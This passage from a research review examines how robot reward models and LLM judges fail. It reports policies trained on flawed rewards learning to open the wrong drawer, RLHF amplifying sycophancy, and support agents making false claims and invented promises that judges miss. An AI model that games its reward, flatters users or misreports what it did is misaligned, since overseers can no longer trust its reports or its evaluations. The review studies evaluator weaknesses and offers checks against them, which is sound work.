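| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

TOPReward mostly tracks the passing of time. Robometer responds to the reversal but stops tracking the task when scenes repeat. GPT-6.1 Sol does well on everything, so general models don't inevitably produce steadily rising scores. Its instructions to keep credit for completed work and lower the score after a setback may have helped.

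Real setbacks were much harder to score than rewound videos. Liu and colleagues recorded matched runs in which the robot made a mistake and then ignored it, fixed it, or tried to fix it and failed. A model passed a run only if its score moved in the right direction at every stage. Guessing the direction at random would pass about 17% of runs. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 33%, and the best evaluator, a newer version of Robo-Dopamine that had seen one demonstration of the task, passed 39%. The standard is debatable, since it requires the score to rise during a repair attempt that is about to fail. Even so, a model that tracks a rewound video almost perfectly can be poor at tracking a real mistake.

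### The same actions in a different order

A task can also require its steps in a particular order. ViSTa, a 2024 dataset from Wybitul and colleagues, was an early test of whether vision-language models could supervise such tasks. It has more than 4,000 videos from a simulated home, real rooms and the game Minecraft, each showing one to eight actions. A model scores how well a video matches each of several descriptions, and the description with the highest score counts as its answer.

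The "general" problems mix videos with different actions and objects, while the "permutation" problems use videos of the same actions in different orders. In one video, for example, someone puts a fork in a sink, turns the water on and picks the fork up. In another, they pick up the fork, put it back in the sink and turn the water on.

CLIP's frames were averaged, so it ignored order and served as a control. It did well on the general problems, even with eight actions, so those problems hardly test order. On the permutation problems, CLIP barely beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer. GPT-4o did better, but its score began to fall after four actions and had roughly halved by eight. These results are two years old, so they are weak evidence about current models.

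An evaluator should also ignore the order of steps when it doesn't matter. Liu and colleagues compared the credit each model gave the same step when the robot did the steps in different valid orders. The credit typically varied by roughly a fifth of its size for GPT-6.1 Sol and about half for Claude Opus 5.5. Some variation may be reasonable, because a step can matter more at one point than at another, but the result suggests that the credit depends on when the step happens as well as on the work done.

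### A benchmark made from real failures

Liang and colleagues built the most detailed test so far, RRM-Bench-1K. Its 1,117 videos show five kinds of robot, controlled by learned policies, attempting 52 tasks, so the failures are ones the robots really made. Many videos are different camera views of the same run, and there are fewer than 220 separate runs.

Annotators marked every completion, failed attempt and loss. A program turned these events into a score that follows the state of the task over time and falls when the robot undoes something it had achieved. Liang and colleagues then grouped runs into four "contrast suites", each of which separates success from something that usually accompanies it.

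| Suite | Example | What the evaluator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Motion without effect | The robot presses a switch, but the switch doesn't flip | Give less credit than for a press that works |
| Broken constraint | The robot puts an item in the wrong basket | Give less credit than for the right basket |
| Lost achievement | The robot shelves a book, then knocks the shelf over | Withdraw the credit |
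| Hidden view | The camera doesn't show where the object ended up | Report that it can't tell, or become less certain |

The 27 evaluators tested were 19 specialised robot reward models, seven general vision-language models, and Jev 1.14, which chooses among fixed answers.

The main test of progress, adapted from *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026), checks whether each evaluator's score moved in the right direction from one second to the next. It covers 17,381 moments at which the state of the task changed, including 1,702 at which progress fell. *Recall* is the share of these falls that an evaluator detected, and *precision* is the share of its reported falls that were real. The falling F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

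Two shortcut controls show how high an evaluator can score without using the video. A predictor that always predicts "rising" is right 90% of the time. Its average F1 for rises and falls is 0.474, higher than half of the specialised evaluators scored with one camera. A control that uses only elapsed time has a VOC of exactly 1.000, higher than any real evaluator, but it detects no falls.

The table also gives Kendall's τ, which measures how well the final scores rank runs of the same task by how much of it the robot completed. A τ of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relation. The general models in the table received each video as a sequence of frames.

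| Evaluator | VOC | Final ranking (τ) | Falls detected | Falling F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 1.000 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 4% | 0.072 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.473 | 26% | 0.214 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.915 | 0.572 | 47% | 0.252 |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.695 | 0.261 | 27% | 0.272 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.891 | 0.601 | 20% | 0.305 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 | 24% | 0.354 |
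| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 24% | 0.366 |

RoboReward-4B is the clearest case of a high VOC hiding a weakness. It can give only five different grades, and its output stayed the same at 73% of the moments when the task changed. This is partly because the test doesn't suit the model, which is mainly meant to grade whole episodes. To get a curve, Liang and colleagues had to have it grade longer and longer parts of each video.

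About half of the 1,702 falls came at the end of failed attempts. The labeling program gave temporary credit during an attempt and took it away if the attempt failed. An evaluator that gave no credit until the cup was on the shelf would therefore miss the fall, though its scores might be quite reasonable. Evaluators probably miss serious problems less often than the low detection rates suggest.

The evaluators do not simply track elapsed time, either. For 17 of the 27, scores correlated more closely with elapsed time than with the state of the task in most runs that included a setback or ended incomplete. But the typical difference between the two correlations was small, at most 0.05 for any evaluator. The evaluators seem to follow a run's overall progress, which usually increases with time, and to respond unreliably to setbacks.

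### Which setbacks evaluators notice

Liang and colleagues compare how often an evaluator detects each kind of setback with how often it reports a fall overall. This comparison allows for false alarms, as paired discrimination does.

By this measure, every general model responded to dropped objects and failed releases, but none responded clearly to objects in the wrong place. When given sequences of frames, the general models detected at most 6% of the 54 falls that followed a wrong placement. In one video, Claude Opus 5.5 raised its score to full completion when a robot released a product into the wrong basket. Unlike a drop, a wrong placement looks like progress unless one checks the destination against the instruction. Some specialised models, including Robometer, did better, but none detected more than half of these falls.

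Robometer also detected 55% of the falls in which the robot lost something it had achieved, and a newer Robo-Dopamine model detected 68%. VLAC-Cut, the best specialised evaluator in the table by falling F1, detected only 15%, and RoboReward detected none. These falls came from only seven runs, so the exact percentages mean little. In the run with the toppled shelf, scores from five of the nine evaluators that Liang and colleagues plotted dropped to almost zero, while VLAC-Cut's score ended higher than before the accident.

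A sensitive evaluator may also raise many false alarms. *RynnValue* shows one run, chosen by the model's developers, in which its own model's score drops sharply during a real setback while Robometer's stays nearly flat. Across RRM-Bench-1K, the smaller RynnValue model detected 51% of falls and Robometer detected 26%, but only 15% of the falls the smaller RynnValue model reported were real.

### Pairs or whole sequences

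For general models, the form of the question matters a great deal. Liang and colleagues used two forms. In a *pair* query, the model sees two frames one second apart and must say whether the task advanced or went backwards. In a *sequence* query, it sees all the frames in order and scores each one from 0 to 100.

| Model | Falls detected, pairs | Reported falls that were real, pairs | Falls detected, sequence | Reported falls that were real, sequence |
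|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36% | 33% | 24% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 33% | 26% | 24% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 29% | 20% | 69% |

All seven general models detected more falls, but also reported more false ones, when given pairs of frames instead of sequences. Liang and colleagues suggest that a pair exposes small local changes, real or not, while a sequence smooths them over. But the rules for answering also differed. A model had to choose a direction for a pair, whereas it could give two frames in a sequence the same score, which counted as a missed fall. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of context from the effect of these rules.

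Gemini 3.8 Flash was also tested with GVL's shuffled frames. It detected 42% of falls, but only 17% of the falls it reported were real. Shuffling stopped the model from assuming steady progress but also made its scores much noisier.

### When the camera can't see the result

Liang and colleagues compared evaluators' accuracy on views that showed the decisive evidence and views of the same run that hid some or all of it. Hiding evidence made 24 of 26 evaluators less accurate. In 22 videos where the camera showed nothing of the task, six of the seven general models still reported progress more than half the time when answering pair queries.

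None of the 27 evaluators could indicate that the decisive view was missing. This is a limitation of the specialised models themselves, which always return a score, but for the general models it results from the prompt, which required an answer of +1 or −1 and ruled out abstaining. The general models might well have indicated that the task wasn't visible if the prompt had allowed it. With sequence queries, their scores stayed nearly constant on these videos, which seems sensible, although the direction test counted it as wrong.

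More camera views can help a model detect setbacks. On runs with three synchronised views, GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 for detecting falling progress in pair queries rose from 0.35 to 0.51 when it received all three. Some of the setbacks it had missed were therefore not visible from the single camera, so a better judge with the same view could not have detected them.

### Good rankings from poor progress curves

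An evaluator can rank final states well without following the process. Suppose an evaluator scores the last frame perfectly and fills in the earlier scores with a straight line up from 0. It gives a successful run 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, and a run that ends one-fifth complete 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20. It ranks the final states perfectly and has a VOC of 1, but it never reports a setback. Real evaluators are less extreme, but they also find the end of a run easier to score because the result is often visible. A drop may last only a second, and training data made up mainly of successful demonstrations contains few examples.

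The models rank runs well enough to be useful. In 28 tasks where some runs got further than others, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete run 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. Liang and colleagues also kept the top-scoring tenth of all runs according to each model. All of the runs selected by Robometer were fully complete, as were 93% of those selected by RoboReward and 87% of those selected by GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with 47% for a random selection. RoboReward is thus one of the best models for filtering runs, even though it is one of the worst at detecting setbacks.

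VLAC-Cut showed the opposite combination. It had the best falling F1 of the specialised evaluators that used one camera, but it gave half of the failed runs in the first two suites a final score as high as a typical completed run's. GPT-6.1 Sol did so for two of the 34 failed runs (6%).

A reward model that ranks final states well is enough for choosing the best of several finished attempts or removing failures from a dataset, provided that the final state shows everything that matters. It will not remove a run in which the robot dropped the cup and then recovered. Even a model that tracked the task's state perfectly might not remove that run if the filter used only the last score.

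Live monitoring is more demanding. With pair queries, GPT-6.1 Sol wrongly reported a fall at 8% of the moments when the task advanced. A run with 14 such moments, about the length of a typical video in the benchmark, would produce one false alarm on average. With sequence queries, only about one run in seven or eight would produce a false alarm, but the model would miss three quarters of the real falls. It also saw the whole video before giving any scores, which a live monitor cannot do.

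Training a robot on the scores is even more demanding, because the robot can exploit errors in them. Liang and colleagues conclude that none of the models they tested is reliable enough yet for monitoring or for rewarding each step of training.

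## What happens when a robot is trained on a reward that credits what looks like progress?

Robot reward models often fail to notice that an object has ended up in the wrong place, as RRM-Bench-1K showed. A robot trained on their scores might learn to misplace objects more often. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two specialised reward models, Robometer and RoboReward-8B. The trained robots completed the requested task more often, but they also performed the right action on the wrong object more often.

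### Opening the wrong drawer

In the main experiment, a simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. A run succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. It was a *wrong-object failure* if the middle drawer ended less open than that and the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. Luo and colleagues determined these outcomes from the simulator's record of the drawers' positions, which the reward models never received.

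The robot's policy (the network that turns camera images into movements) had first learned from demonstrations. In 512 test runs, it succeeded 17% of the time and pulled the wrong drawer 14% of the time. In each training run, the policy then made 5,040 attempts, and training made high-scoring behaviour more likely. Robometer was given eight frames of each attempt, and the reward was its estimated probability of success at the last frame. As a control, Luo and colleagues trained other copies of the policy with a reward based on the true final position of the middle drawer.

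| Reward | Training runs | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer, success probability | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, progress and success | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True drawer position | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Wrong-object failures rose by 9 to 14 points in each of the five Robometer runs in the first row, and by at most 4 points in the control runs. Three more runs with each of these two rewards gave similar results. The policies, the task and the training method were the same, so the reward must have caused the difference.

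The second row uses the recipe that Robometer's developers recommend, which adds up predicted progress during the run and stops once the success probability passes 0.6. Crediting progress did not help, because pulling the wrong drawer also looks like progress.

In about half of the extra successes across all eight Robometer runs, the robot also pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm. Successes without this side effect rose by 5 points, compared with 11 points in the control runs.

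Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different drawer layout and a policy that had already had some training on both reward models. Success rose by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8 points. They compared 2,560 test runs with the initial policy's runs from the same starting conditions. Among runs that had initially failed in other ways, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 initial successes became wrong-object failures, so the increase in these failures came mainly from runs that had already failed in other ways.

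They also ran the policies from the first layout on a real arm and cabinet, without further training.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true drawer position | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Each row covers 120 trials. The 14-point gap in wrong-object failures between the two trained groups has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so the effect carries over to a real robot, though its size is uncertain. The rise in success after Robometer training could be due to chance.

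### Changing the instruction instead of the video

An *instruction-swap test* shows whether a reward model's score depends on which drawer the robot was told to open. The tester keeps the video fixed, changes the instruction and scores the run again. Luo and colleagues applied this test to 3,584 drawer runs.

| Instruction given to Robometer | Mean score, middle drawer opened | Mean score, upper drawer opened instead |
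|---|---|---|
| "Open the middle drawer" | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| "Open the top drawer" | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| "Pick up the cup" | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Robometer clearly uses the instruction, since almost all credit disappears when the instruction mentions a cup. But when the instruction asked for the top drawer, the second score should have been higher than the first, and the first score's lead widened. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake. Both models seem to give credit for opening a drawer regardless of which one it is.

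This is reliance on a surface cue, which differs from endpoint-only judgment. The last frame shows which drawer is open, so an evaluator that read the final state correctly would reject these runs. The control reward was endpoint-only, and it barely increased wrong-object failures. However, it did not account for the upper drawer, so successes that also pulled out that drawer rose by about 4 points.

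The weakness extends beyond drawers. In RoboValue, Liu and colleagues changed one part of the instruction for successful runs and counted how often each evaluator gave more credit under the original instruction. Random scores would favor the original half the time.

| Evaluator | Object changed | Action changed |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer-4B | 54% | 85% |
| TOPReward-32B | 58% | 65% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | 94% |
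| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% | 90% |
| Flora | 81% | 95% |

RoboReward-8B gave the original instruction the higher score in only 36% of the object tests, but half of its results were ties, partly because it gives coarse grades. In one example from *TrustRoboReward* (2026), it gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that moved an egg when the instruction was to put an onion in a pot.

Robometer's training may explain part of the pattern. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) criticised RoboReward for rewarding robots that picked up the wrong object, and trained Robometer to give no credit when a video was paired with another task's instruction. But if the other task usually involves a different action or room, a model can learn to reject the mismatch without identifying the object. Luo and colleagues recommend training examples with the same action on another object in the same scene. That may not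 be enough, because RoboReward's training already included near-miss instructions (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026, *ROBOREWARD*).

Test results also depend on which wrong instructions the tester uses. When Liu and colleagues took wrong instructions from other tasks, Robometer gave the correct instruction the most credit in 82% of runs, so an auditor who tried only "pick up the cup" would have passed it.

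### Why the accuracy score looked good

Developers often measure a reward model by its *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect model gets 1 and random scoring gets 0.5. Robometer got 0.850 on the initial policy's 512 drawer runs, which looks good.

Those runs contained 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures. Let S, W and N stand for these three groups, and F for all 424 failures. The overall AUROC is a weighted average of two separate ones:

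A(S, F) = λ A(S, W) + (1 − λ) A(S, N), where λ = 72/424 ≈ 0.17.

Robometer's AUROC was 0.914 for successes against other failures but only 0.539 against wrong-object failures. Putting these into the formula gives

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.850.

Robometer could hardly distinguish the right drawer from the wrong one, but that comparison made up only 17% of the average. Even if it had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the average would still have been 0.76.

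Lee and colleagues found a strong correlation (r = 0.83) between a reward model's accuracy on held-out runs and the success of simulated robots trained on it. The drawer results are compatible with that finding, since success rose. But the drawer results also show that a developer who checks both accuracy and success can still miss a growing fault without also counting failures by type.

### Which outcomes become more common

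Training can favor the wrong drawer even when the reward model scores it lower than the right one. Robometer gave wrong-object failures a mean score of 0.61 and successes 0.64, and both became more common. Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard result about training that penalizes change.

Let π₀ be the initial policy and r(τ) the reward for trajectory τ. *KL-regularised* training looks for the policy π that maximises

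average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL term measures how far the new policy's runs have moved from the old policy's, and β sets the price of moving. A large β means weak optimisation, in which the policy stays close to where it began. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), the best policy is the old one with each run reweighted by its reward:

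π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) × e^(r(τ)/β).

So a run with a higher reward gets a larger weight. To find the new share of an outcome such as "opened the wrong drawer", multiply its old share by the average weight of its runs and divide by the average weight of all runs. When β is large, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, which gives

new share ≈ old share × (1 + (mean reward of the outcome − mean reward of all runs) / β).

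Training makes an outcome more common if its mean reward is above the overall mean. On the drawer task, most runs were failures other than wrong-object failures. These averaged about 0.18, which pulled the overall mean down to 0.32. Successes and wrong-object failures both averaged far above that, so both became more common while the other failures became rarer.

For example, suppose every run gets the mean score for its outcome and β is 1. The weights are then e^0.64 ≈ 1.90 for a success, e^0.61 ≈ 1.84 for a wrong-object failure and e^0.18 ≈ 1.20 for any other failure. Successes rise from 17% to 23% of runs, wrong-object failures from 14% to 18%, and other failures fall from 69% to 58%.

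The rule also suggests that the problem is worst for policies that mostly fail. If 95% of runs were successes, 3% were wrong-object failures and 2% were other failures, the same scores would give a mean of about 0.63. Wrong-object failures, at 0.61, would be slightly below the mean, so they should become rarer.

The same mathematics applies to language models. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) showed in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that training makes a model agree with a user's false belief more often if the reward model gives agreement a higher average score than correcting the user. They also proved a similar result for choosing the highest-scoring of several answers, so using a reward model only for selection does not avoid the problem.

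Under strong optimisation, the average matters less than which runs score highest. Luo and colleagues tested this with a simpler policy that could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise, each producing different movements. In one drawer experiment, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 runs, while successes fell from 12 to 4. A developer would notice this, but the milder case is easier to miss because success is still rising.

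The formula is a better guide to large effects than to exact numbers. Real training only approximates it and can create new behaviour, which reweighting cannot do. Luo and colleagues reweighted the initial drawer runs until their average reward had risen as much as it did in Robometer training. This predicted a 7-point rise in wrong-object failures, and they measured a 10-point rise over eight runs. For the control reward, it predicted that these failures would fall by 2.5 points, but they rose by 1.9, which could be chance.

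### Which runs compete with each other

The overall mean is the right comparison only if one kind of run can replace any other. Luo and colleagues' second task did not meet this condition. A robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that was either blue or almost the same red. The initial policy had learned from demonstrations that stacked each cube half the time, and it mostly chose a cube by its position. It could choose only one position, so stacks of the decoy took the place of stacks of the target.

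Robometer tended to give a stack a higher score when the robot took the cube from one of the two positions, whichever cube was there. When the near-red decoy was in that position, wrong stacks scored 0.67 on average and correct ones 0.55. As Luo and colleagues predicted, training on Robometer's scores favored the decoy, and wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of runs. Training on the true outcome eliminated wrong stacks. When the researchers swapped the cubes, the target was in the higher-scoring position, and training on Robometer's scores eliminated wrong stacks too.

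These predictions are impressive, but making them required knowing how the policy chose. With the cubes swapped, wrong stacks averaged 0.52, below correct stacks (0.73) but above the mean of all runs (0.34). Someone using the drawer rule here would have predicted the opposite.

### A check before training

The rule needs only runs from the initial policy, so a developer can apply it before training:

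1. Run the initial policy on the test cases.
2. Label each run as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every run with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward model if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the runs they compete with.

Luo and colleagues compared the check's predictions with the results of nine studies. The rewards marked "repaired" come from videos in which the researchers had put the other objects back in place. The table compares wrong-object failures with all runs for the drawer task and with correct stacks for the stacking task.

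| Study | Wrong-object mean | Competing mean | Predicted rise? | Wrong-object failures, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer success score | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes (made afterwards) | 14%, 25% |
| Drawer, Robometer recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 14%, 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14%, 26% |
| Drawer, second policy, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes (made afterwards) | 17%, 20% |
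| Drawer, repaired Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 14%, 16% |
| Stacking, decoy in favored position | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20%, 69% |
| Stacking, cubes swapped | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18%, 0% |
| Stacking, near-red and blue decoys | 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18%, 0% |
| Stacking, repaired Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 20%, 0% |

Luo and colleagues made nine predictions, seven of them in advance, and all nine held when they compared each result with training on the true outcome. The small rise for the repaired drawer reward matches the rise under the control.

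The nine studies cover only two tasks, so they are less varied than they might appear. On the drawer task, the check predicted a rise for every reward except the repaired one. In the study with both decoy colours, the prediction also depended on pooling the two colours, because the same comparison would have predicted a rise for the near-red decoy alone.

Even so, the check is worth running because it took only 120 to 512 runs, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. It also works on real footage if a person labels the videos. On the real robot's runs before training, Robometer gave wrong-object failures a mean score of 0.59, against 0.10 for all runs, so the check would have given a warning there too.

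Someone must still know which failure to look for. *Position* (2026) reports that three robot reward models also overrated real runs that people rejected as unsafe or poorly executed. The rule could cover those faults only after someone had defined and labelled them. The check will also miss any fault that the initial policy never produces.

### Putting the other objects back

Limiting how far the policy moves from its starting point does not solve the problem. In the second drawer study, wrong-object failures rose steadily as the policy moved away. Luo and colleagues also tried subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer". This made the ranking worse, because Robometer gave successes even higher scores under the wrong instruction.

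Their repair changes the video instead of the reward model. After a run ends, the simulator goes through each of the eight frames and moves every object the instruction does not name back to its initial position. It leaves the robot and the named object as they were, redraws the frames and passes them to Robometer. A robot that pulled the upper drawer now appears in front of a drawer that never moved, so there is no apparent progress to reward.

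With this *re-rendered reward*, drawer success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points. Both changes were almost the same as with the true drawer position. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong stacks disappeared. On the real robot, policies trained this way had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for ordinary Robometer training.

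Luo and colleagues also redrew the frames without moving any objects back, to check whether redrawing alone could explain the change in scores. Without the reset, wrong stacks rose from 26 to between 47 and 91 out of 128 runs, and wrong-object failures on the drawer task rose from 72 to 133 out of 512. The difference therefore came from resetting the objects.

They also tried a simpler rule that gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm. On the drawer task, the initial policy had moved another drawer by more than 1 mm in 85 of its 88 successes. Training on this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25.

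The repair needs no labels, but it requires a simulator that can restore each object's position, so it can't directly score training on a physical robot. It also depends on knowing which objects should stay put. If a robot must move a box to reach a cup, putting the box back could make a correct run look impossible.

The reset also hides side effects. A robot that opens both the middle and upper drawers gets the same kind of picture as one that opens only the middle drawer, so although the reset stopped Robometer from rewarding the wrong drawer, it gave the robot no reason to leave that drawer alone. The share of runs in which the upper drawer moved more than 20 mm still rose by about 5 points under the re-rendered reward, much as it did under the control.

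## Do language-model judges notice faults that leave an agent's final answer unchanged?

When a robot opens the wrong drawer, the last video frame usually shows the mistake. A software agent can make a mistake that doesn't show in the final result, such as refunding an eligible customer without first checking eligibility. Companies that deploy agents rarely have an answer key for each request, so they often ask an LLM judge to read the reply, or the whole record, and decide whether the agent acted properly.

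### Successes with a violation along the way

Cao and colleagues found violations in 27% to 78% of τ-bench successes. They counted a success as clean only if the agent followed the policy, described it correctly, reported the customer's data correctly, did what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question. The table shows how many runs reached the right final state and how many of those were clean.

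| Agent | Shop: success | Shop: clean success | Airline: success | Airline: clean success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

On the shop tasks, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking on ordinary success but came last on clean success. GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts on 58% of these tasks, but all four were clean successes on only 24%.

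The counts come from a GPT-5 judge that saw the policy, the benchmark's answer and the full transcript. The manual review of the airline runs covered only those the judge had flagged, so it could reveal false alarms but not missed violations. GPT-5 also judged its own runs and may have been lenient with them.

Many of these violations were visible in the agent's messages. In the airline tasks, false statements about policy or data made up 35% of GPT-5's violations, 65% of Kimi's and 55% of Mistral's. A database check misses a false statement, but a judge given the messages and the facts could catch it. A skipped eligibility check is harder to catch because it may not change the database or the messages.

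### A support desk with planted faults

To test judges on such faults, Mohammadi built a simulated support desk where a script handles refund requests. The script verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, checks eligibility, issues the refund or passes the case to a human, and replies. In two of the six kinds of case, a refund is due, either in full or minus a restocking fee. In the other four, such as when the refund window has expired, the script should pass the case to a human. The payment tool will issue a refund even if the script hasn't checked eligibility.

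Mohammadi made each faulty run by editing one part of a correct run and replaying it, so the tools' responses were genuine. The test set has 100 correct runs and 50 runs with each of six faults, 400 in all. Five judges assessed them:

- a program that checks eight fixed rules
- a reply-only judge, which is the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 with access to the customer's request and the agent's reply
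- a step-checking judge, which is the same model with access to every thought, tool call and tool response, and an instruction to check each step
- a smaller step-checking judge, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1
- a majority vote over three answers from the larger step-checking judge

The table compares the reply-only judge with the larger step-checking judge. Recall is the share of faulty runs that a judge flags.

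| Fault | Does the reply change? | Reply-only: recall | Reply-only: paired discrimination | Step-checking: recall | Step-checking: paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Looks up the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Skips the eligibility check | No | 74% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
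| Refunds the wrong amount | No | 76% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Stops too early | Yes | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |

The rule checker caught every fault of four types but missed all the repeated order look-ups and invented promises. None of its rules covered the sequence of tool calls or the text of the reply.

### Why recall misleads

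The reply-only judge could not have noticed any wrong refunds, because the reply was word for word the same as in the correct run. Its recall of 76% is therefore not evidence that it usually notices them.

Paired discrimination corrects this by comparing each faulty run with its clean parent. For n pairs,

Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) / n,

where b₁₀ is the number of pairs in which the judge flags only the faulty run, and b₀₁ the number in which it flags only the clean parent. Pairs with the same verdict on both runs add nothing. For the invented promises, the reply-only judge flagged only the faulty run in 10 of 50 pairs and only the parent in 2, so Δ = (10 − 2)/50 = +0.16. Its recall was 50%, but most of the faulty runs it flagged had parents that it flagged too.

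When the fault left the reply unchanged, the judge gave the same verdict, confidence and explanation in all 151 pairs that Mohammadi could compare.

Recall still differed between the hidden faults because it depended on the kind of case. The reply-only judge flagged 13 of 17 correct full refunds, but none of the 50 correct runs in three of the kinds of case where no refund was due. A wrong refund can only occur where a refund is due, and the judge often flagged those replies even when the refund was correct. Each faulty run therefore needs to be compared with the correct run it was made from, because subtracting the judge's overall false-alarm rate of 33% would still leave 43 percentage points of apparent detection on wrong refunds.

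Grouping the faults by their effect on the result doesn't solve the problem either. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong or missed refund and 45% of those that left the result intact. After pairing, these figures fall to +0.39 and +0.05. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites the 45% as the rate at which judges detect faults behind a correct answer, but omits the paired figure, which shows that almost none of those flags came from detecting the fault.

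The reply-only judge's recall on the hidden faults was also unstable. It fell from 34–76% to 20–26% when Mohammadi reran the judge on newer software for running the model, while paired discrimination stayed at zero.

### Crossing what the judge sees with what it is asked

The reply-only judge received less information than the step-checking judge and was also asked a narrower question. To separate the effects of these two differences, Mohammadi ran the 14-billion-parameter model with all four combinations of input and question. He recorded his predictions beforehand and also had the missing clean parents judged, so that every fault had a clean parent for comparison.

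| What the judge saw | Instruction | Paired discrimination, reply unchanged | Paired discrimination, reply changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 0.00 | +0.46 | 23% |
| Request and reply | Check each step | −0.01 | +0.49 | 16% |
| All steps | Judge the reply | +0.69 | +0.60 | 0% |
| All steps | Check each step | +1.00 | +0.53 | 0% |

Telling a judge to check steps it could not see had no effect. (The −0.01 comes from one pair in which the model gave different verdicts on identical input.) Showing it the steps raised paired discrimination to +0.69, even when it was told to report a fault only if the reply gave it a reason to.

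The remaining gap came entirely from two of the four hidden faults. The judge that was asked only about the reply flagged all 100 runs in which the agent had skipped the eligibility check or refunded the wrong amount. It flagged 32 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up an invented product and 6 of the 50 in which it repeated an order look-up. These last two faults had no effect on the reply or the money, so a judge asked only about the reply could reasonably not flag them. The instruction seems to have had more effect on which faults the judge reported than on its ability to find them.

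These figures come from one small model, one prompt and one support desk, but any judge given only the request and the reply would average zero on the hidden faults.

### Faults that step-checking judges missed

Although the judge read every step, it missed the invented promise in the agent's reply in 41 of 50 runs. Each promise was one of four sentences, such as a claim that the agent had cancelled a linked subscription, though the record mentions no subscription. The judge flagged the promise of a €10 voucher all 8 times, but it flagged the other three promises only once in 42 runs. In at least 11 of the 41 misses, the judge repeated the invented claim in its explanation and accepted it. A separate check that compares each statement in the reply with the record might catch these promises, but Mohammadi didn't test one.

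The 8-billion-parameter judge flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including all 100 correct ones. Its recall was 99% and its paired discrimination was about zero. Its F1 of 0.85 is high only because three quarters of the runs were faulty. It named the right step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, so its output contained some information about where the fault was, even though its verdict gave almost none about whether there was one. This could be a limit of the model or of the prompt.

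Taking a majority vote over three answers tripled the judging time and brought no measurable gain, because the three answers usually missed the same faults. For 32 of the 42 invented promises that the vote missed, none of the three answers flagged the run.

The step-checking judge did worse on runs by a real agent, whose faults differed from the planted ones. Mohammadi's automatic checks found 13 faulty runs out of 60, all of which had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of these 13, and the reply-only judge flagged 11. But the reply-only judge also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that passed the checks, while the step-checking judge flagged 4.

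### Judges that see the steps but not the rules

A judge can recognise a forbidden action only if it knows what is forbidden. Im ran two agents, GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, through 2,160 customer-service conversations on τ²-bench. A GPT-4.1 mini judge saw the messages and tool calls but not the company's policy. When it judged runs twice, it gave the same verdict on 98% of them, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56%. It passed 92% of the runs that the benchmark marked as failures.

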